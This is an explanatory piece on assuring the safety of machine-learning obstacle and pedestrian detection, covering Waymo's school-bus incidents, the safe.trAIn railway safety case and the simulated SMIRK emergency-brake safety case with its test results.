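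The final causes have not yet been established. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA wants to find out what caused them.

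Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations miss any violation that nobody records and reports, and schools close in summer. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company also says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If Waymo checked each of those encounters itself, a few weeks of term without a violation would be much better evidence than the lack of citations.

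Waymo also kept its cars running while the cause was uncertain. The school district asked it to stop operating when buses were picking up and dropping off children, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless vehicle safety, asks what criteria a company should use for such a decision, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he mentions safety drivers as another option. Waymo was more cautious after problems in construction zones, when it restricted freeway driving until it had identified and addressed the root causes, according to its recall report published by NHTSA (2026). A similar restriction around school buses would have limited the harm from an incomplete explanation of the cause.

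### Why generalising is harder for trains

No published rail investigation appears to trace a driverless train's missed obstacle from the recording to a confirmed failure class. Hardly any trains run without drivers on open track, so there have been few opportunities. Projects that find such misses in trials may also keep the results private.

Getting from one case to a class of failures takes much longer in rail because obstacles are rare. Suppose, as before, that a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, and that 3% of obstacles are in the suspected failure class. A fleet of 100 trains running 20 hours a day would take about 23 years to meet 50 cases. One city car with 60 relevant encounters an hour, 3% of them in the class, would take 28 hours. Waymo's engineers could notice a rise in school-bus violations within weeks, but a railway could not use service data to detect a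 similar rise in the number of people its trains fail to detect.

The railway has to stage most of its new test cases, and each one takes time on a closed track. It can also use ordinary recordings from passing trains, which show many people in grey coats on platforms and beside level crossings. If the model misses them more often than people in bright clothing at the same distance and in the same light, it probably has the same weakness with people on the track. The railway would still need to stage some cases with dummies between the rails, where the background is different, but it could use the recordings to decide which conditions to stage first.

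## Two published safety cases and what they could not show

Two research projects have tried to assemble these pieces into a safety case and published how they did it. In Germany, safe.trAIn built an example case for the obstacle detection function of a driverless regional train. It has published its method, with worked examples for parts of the train. In Sweden, a group of companies and researchers built SMIRK, an emergency brake that stops a car for pedestrians but exists only in a simulator. They released their whole safety case, with the software and 185 GB of images, so outsiders can check its numbers as well as its reasoning.

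Both projects draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main claim stands at the top and branches into smaller claims until a piece of evidence supports each one. The assumptions behind a claim appear beside it. The projects differ in how they decide which smaller claims they need.

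### The 22 concerns in safe.trAIn

safe.trAIn starts from the known weaknesses of machine learning. The project calls them AI safety concerns and defines them as AI-specific issues that may make a system less safe. Its engineers took lists of such concerns from the literature, kept those that apply to a driverless train, and ended up with 22. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, go through all of them.

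| How the project deals with the concern | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements and tests on the data or the model | Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, badly split data, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Reviews, documentation and established development practice | Inadequate ODD, poorly planned performance requirements, poor documentation, too little transparency, untrustworthy data sources, poorly understood data, poor model design, integration errors |
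| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | Hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| Mitigation not shown | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name methods for checking 17 of the 22 concerns but report no measurements, so their paper doesn't show how the train's models performed. They write that the project created and assessed an example safety case limited to certain functions, but they don't report what the assessors concluded.

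### Inaccurate labels in the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues show how to turn a concern into evidence for one component, the track detector, which marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. It learns from images labeled by people, who can interpret the task differently. One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. Neural networks tolerate random errors of this kind fairly well, but they can learn a systematic error.

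"Inaccurate labels" is too vague to test, so the engineers split it into sub-goals and give each one requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling process is sound | Annotators follow quality guidelines and pass a test on them | Guidelines and test results |
| The accuracy of the labels and its effect on the model are known | Inspectors check more than *x*% of the labels; wrong labels change the model's score by at most *ε* | Inspection report; comparison of two models |
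| Software finds suspicious labels | People correct or remove every image that scores below a threshold | List of flagged images |

For the comparison, engineers train one model on accurate labels and an identical one on labels they have deliberately made worse. They then test both on the same accurately labelled images. If *F* is the model and PI its performance, the requirement is

|PI(*F* trained on accurate labels) − PI(*F* trained on inaccurate labels)| ≤ *ε*.

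PI is the average intersection over union between the track that the model marks and the true track. Suppose the two models score 0.90 and 0.87. They pass if *ε* is 0.05 and fail if it is 0.02. Schnitzer and colleagues leave all such thresholds as symbols and recommend that experts in safety, AI and railways set them together. The experts would have little evidence for choosing them, because nobody knows how often a drop of 0.03 would make the function treat a person on the track as a bystander.

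The percentage *x* is also a doubtful measure. If inspectors check 5% of 1,000 labels and find no errors in those 50, up to 6% of the labels could still be wrong. With 100,000 labels, the same 5% check would lower that limit to 0.06%. The requirement should therefore state the number of labels checked.

A bigger weakness is that the labels could meet every requirement and still be systematically wrong, like RailSem19's labels for plants between the rails. If the guidelines had told annotators to label such plants as track, annotators who did so would have passed the test and satisfied the inspectors. The software probably wouldn't have flagged the error either, because it looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest. Someone would have to question the guidelines themselves to find the error, and the requirements don't include that step.

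### The four concerns safe.trAIn left open

The reasons why safe.trAIn couldn't show that it had dealt with four of the concerns are quite different.

- **Synthetic data.** Researchers can measure the gap between synthetic and real images, and the project had worked out an argument for handling it. But Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the gap to be harmless, and the project couldn't show it either.
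- **Corner cases.** Engineers would need a method for finding the difficult cases within an ODD, so that they could test the model on them. In service, the train would also need a reliable way to detect scenes unlike its training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The project didn't work on this. A safety case would have to cover uncertainty about the domain, noise in the data and gaps in what the model has learned.
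- **Data drift.** This is a gradual change in what the sensors record. Methods for detecting it exist, but the project hadn't applied them to the train.

All four concerns affect whether test results will hold in service. Zeller and Schnitzer also call for a dependable runtime monitor for corner cases, uncertainty and data drift, but the monitors tested so far raise too many false alarms or do worst in unfamiliar conditions. The project made the most progress on concerns that developers can settle in the office by checking data, reviewing designs and running tests.

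The open concerns also weaken the evidence on some concerns that are considered to have suitable methods, such as robustness. Engineers test robustness by altering real images to imitate sensor noise, bad light, dirt on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion, then requiring a minimum score for each condition. But a good score on these synthetic images is weak evidence of robustness if nobody can show that the model responds to added fog, for example, as it does to real fog.

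The project dismissed concept drift, a change in what the right answer is, because people won't evolve much during the lifetime of a train. That is fair for people, but new kinds of vehicle will appear at level crossings during the decades a train is in service. The project could treat these vehicles as data drift, which is one of the concerns it left open.

Even a safety case that dealt with all 22 concerns wouldn't show how often the train fails to detect a person. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their method doesn't estimate the probability of harm and is only one part of a safety case. Testing the project's target of a 1% miss rate per obstacle would still require a separate set of 300 encounters.

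### SMIRK and the six stages of AMLAS

The SMIRK team started from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process developed by researchers at the University of York. AMLAS divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each, with gaps for developers to fill in. Reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous if it doesn't suit the system, and Paterson and colleagues present explicit patterns as a way to reduce that risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team did at each stage.

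| AMLAS stage | Work on SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Scope | Identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
| Safety requirements | Set six performance and four robustness requirements |
| Data | Generated images of eight human figures and five simple shapes in the simulator |
| Learning | Trained the model on three of the figures and tested it on two others |
| Verification | Had engineers from another company test it on the remaining three |
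| Deployment | Ran the complete system through 38 scenarios |

In SMIRK, a radar detects an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if every check passes.

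The team chose an extremely narrow ODD to keep the work manageable. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, by day, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The ODD excludes people sitting or lying on the road.

SMIRK is meant to run only in the simulator, so the gap between synthetic and real images, which safe.trAIn couldn't close, doesn't arise. But the safety case's conclusion also holds only in the simulator, and Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. In earlier work, they also found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators.

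### What the SMIRK tests measured

The engineers who did the verification had not helped develop the model. The table gives the main limits and their results, with and without the anomaly detector.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
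| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but the result in the last row fails the requirement as written. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. In the results, they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3%, which the component meets, and don't explain the change.

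The limits have a weak basis. The team took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of accidents.

The network alone produced too many false positives to pass, so the component needed the anomaly detector. Within 80 m, the detector removed 307 false positives but also rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian, about nine for each false positive removed. Roughly half of the network's false positives were children it had drawn a poor box around, so braking for them would have been right.

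The published tables also show whom the anomaly detector rejected. The verification data contain one woman, one child and one man, a construction worker.

| Figure | Images missed by the network | Images missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The training data had no construction worker, so his clothes were probably unlike any the detector was trained on. By the standards of the previous section, this is a strong candidate for a failure class, and it is worrying because the ODD includes road workers. Borg and colleagues note which figures the network found difficult, but they don't include the worker in their log of erroneous behaviour. All the additional misses happened within 50 m. Once SMIRK has rejected an object,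 it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking at all.

Most of the monitors described earlier respond to uncertainty by slowing or stopping the vehicle, but in SMIRK uncertainty prevents braking. This is defensible in a car with a driver. The team judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do nothing about sudden, unnecessary braking. A driverless car has nobody to brake for the missed pedestrian, so its developers couldn't reuse this part of the argument.

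The roughly 209,000 verification images show only three human figures, in 1,848 simulated walks. If the network failed on a tenth of all possible appearances, a sample of three would have a 73% chance of including none of those appearances.

The team then tested the whole system. The pedestrian scenarios could combine position, distance, appearance, speeds and direction in 2,430 ways, and a program chose 25 combinations that cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at 11 km/h and once at 58 km/h. In the faster collision, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car at 3 m/s. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked but barely slowed the car, although immediate braking at 7 m/s², the rate assumed earlier for a city car, would have cut the impact speed to about 22 km/h. Both collisions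 count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. The other 13 scenarios used simple shapes such as cones, and SMIRK did not brake in any of them.

### Size and completeness

AMLAS required 34 documents and data sets even for one pedestrian on an empty road. The team also held two formal inspections, in which reviewers read a specification separately and then compared their findings. They used the overlap to estimate how much work remained, with the same kind of calculation used for obstacles that both a driver and a detection function overlook.

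Borg and colleagues call their SMIRK case complete, meaning that it has an entry for everything AMLAS requires, which anyone can check. Zeller and Schnitzer object that the case is huge and that it remains unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough. They use "complete" to mean that the entries cover everything that could make the component dangerous, and the construction worker example suggests that they don't. The objection applies equally to safe.trAIn, since Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that lists of concerns are not presented as complete and advise engineers to extend them.

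### The two cases and the four shared problems

| Shared problem | Project | Claim | Evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive role for machine learning | safe.trAIn | The function is acceptable once every concern is dealt with | Methods for 17 of 22 concerns | How many obstacles the function misses |
| | SMIRK | The component recognises pedestrians in time | Miss rates on simulated images; 25 scenarios | How many collisions it prevents compared with a driver alone |
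| Security attacks | safe.trAIn | Attacks on the track detector's images are negligibly unlikely | A written argument that experts approve | Any test of an attack |
| | SMIRK | None | None | The whole subject |
| Environmental conditions | safe.trAIn | The ODD is sufficiently complete, and the track detector is robust within it | A documented ODD process; planned tests with altered images | Corner cases, data drift, realism of the altered images |
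| | SMIRK | The component works throughout its ODD | Systematic variation of distance, angle and speed | Other weather, other traffic, real roads |
| Generalising from one error | safe.trAIn | Analysis finds no unknown weakness in the track detector | A planned search with altered scenes | Results of the search |
| | SMIRK | The log describes the known errors | Weak results for distant children and people at the edge of the image | Why the anomaly detector rejects the worker |

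Neither case includes an estimate of how much safety the model adds. For SMIRK, that depends on what the system is compared with, which the safety case doesn't specify. The system can prevent collisions in a car that would otherwise have no emergency brake. If the alternative is a car that brakes for every object its radar detects, the camera network can only cancel braking, so its benefit is fewer needless stops.

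Security is the weakest part of both safety cases. Borg and colleagues leave it out because the road standard they follow, ISO 21448, excludes attacks, though they recommend studying safety and security together. The safe.trAIn argument relies on a risk analysis that judged the likelihood of such attacks negligible. Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers question the benefit of making models resistant to them. But a newly published attack could invalidate the risk analysis, and the project requires only that a team of experts approve the argument, without setting a date to review it.

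Unlike safe.trAIn, SMIRK provides error data that outsiders can search. The network missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians who were only partly in the picture, or 16%. It also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 m, so these are almost certainly the same images. If so, all the network's close-range misses belong to one failure class, people entering or leaving the camera's view. The team knew that such pedestrians were difficult to detect and recorded this. But they were the only partly hidden people in its tests, so the results don't show how well the network would detect somebody behind a parked van.

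### Who judges the case

For a train in the EU, the independent assessor checks the company's reasoning about risk, and the European Union Agency for Railways or a national authority then decides whether to authorise the vehicle. For a car, a national authority approves each type before sale, usually based on tests by a specialist organisation. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can step in afterwards, as it did with Waymo's school-bus recall.

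SMIRK has had no such judge. Only the project's own members and a scientific journal's referees reviewed it. Borg and colleagues report that the companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can stall such a project completely. The team therefore largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A real approval requires a company to sign the safety case and answer for it.

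Schnitzer and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for its requirement that high-risk AI systems be robust. The Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply that requirement directly to trains or cars, because both have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules about AI under those laws. Manufacturers therefore have to watch the railway and vehicle rules for any new duties.

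### What a retrained model sets off

Railway companies usually update safety-critical software at intervals of months or years because each new assessment takes so long. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect trained models to need continual updates, since no dataset covers every case. Anomalies in service, changes in the surroundings or new laws that require additional tests can all make retraining necessary.

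They therefore designed a development loop for safe.trAIn in which every stage adds evidence to the safety case. Engineers define the ODD, prepare the data, and design, train and test the model. They combine it with the conventional software and test the result in simulation, then on the train's computers and sensors. Field tests follow, first in shadow mode and later with the new model controlling the train. If an independent assessor accepts the safety case, the train enters service, where monitors collect unfamiliar scenes for the next round.

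Much of the appeal of the loop lies in automation, but software can regenerate only part of the evidence.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Checks of labels and data | Software repeats most of them; experts have to interpret some of the plots |
| Training curves, performance and robustness tests | Software repeats them |
| Tests in simulation and on the target hardware | Software could repeat them, but automating this was still a challenge in 2023 |
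| Design reviews and justifications | People write them; software can produce some of the documentation |
| Hazard analysis | Safety experts update it with the help of tools |
| Tests on the track and in shadow mode | Trains have to run again |
| Independent assessment | The assessor has to decide again |

Repeated tests on the same data also lose value once developers have retrained the model in response to the results. AMLAS requires verification data that have not influenced training, so somebody has to keep collecting new data. For obstacles on a railway, this is the slowest task.

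One open question that Zeller and colleagues list is how an assessor could reuse earlier results after the system changes. Existing rules allow for small changes by requiring a railway company to judge whether a change is significant, and a carmaker to determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved. Neither rule covers how much of the old evidence still counts when every weight in the network may be different. It would help to agree in advance on the evidence for each type of change, as with security patches, but a retrained model would still need new encounters. If staging and assessing those takes five months, as in the earlier example, the railway can release about two new models a year, however quickly the software repeats the other tests.
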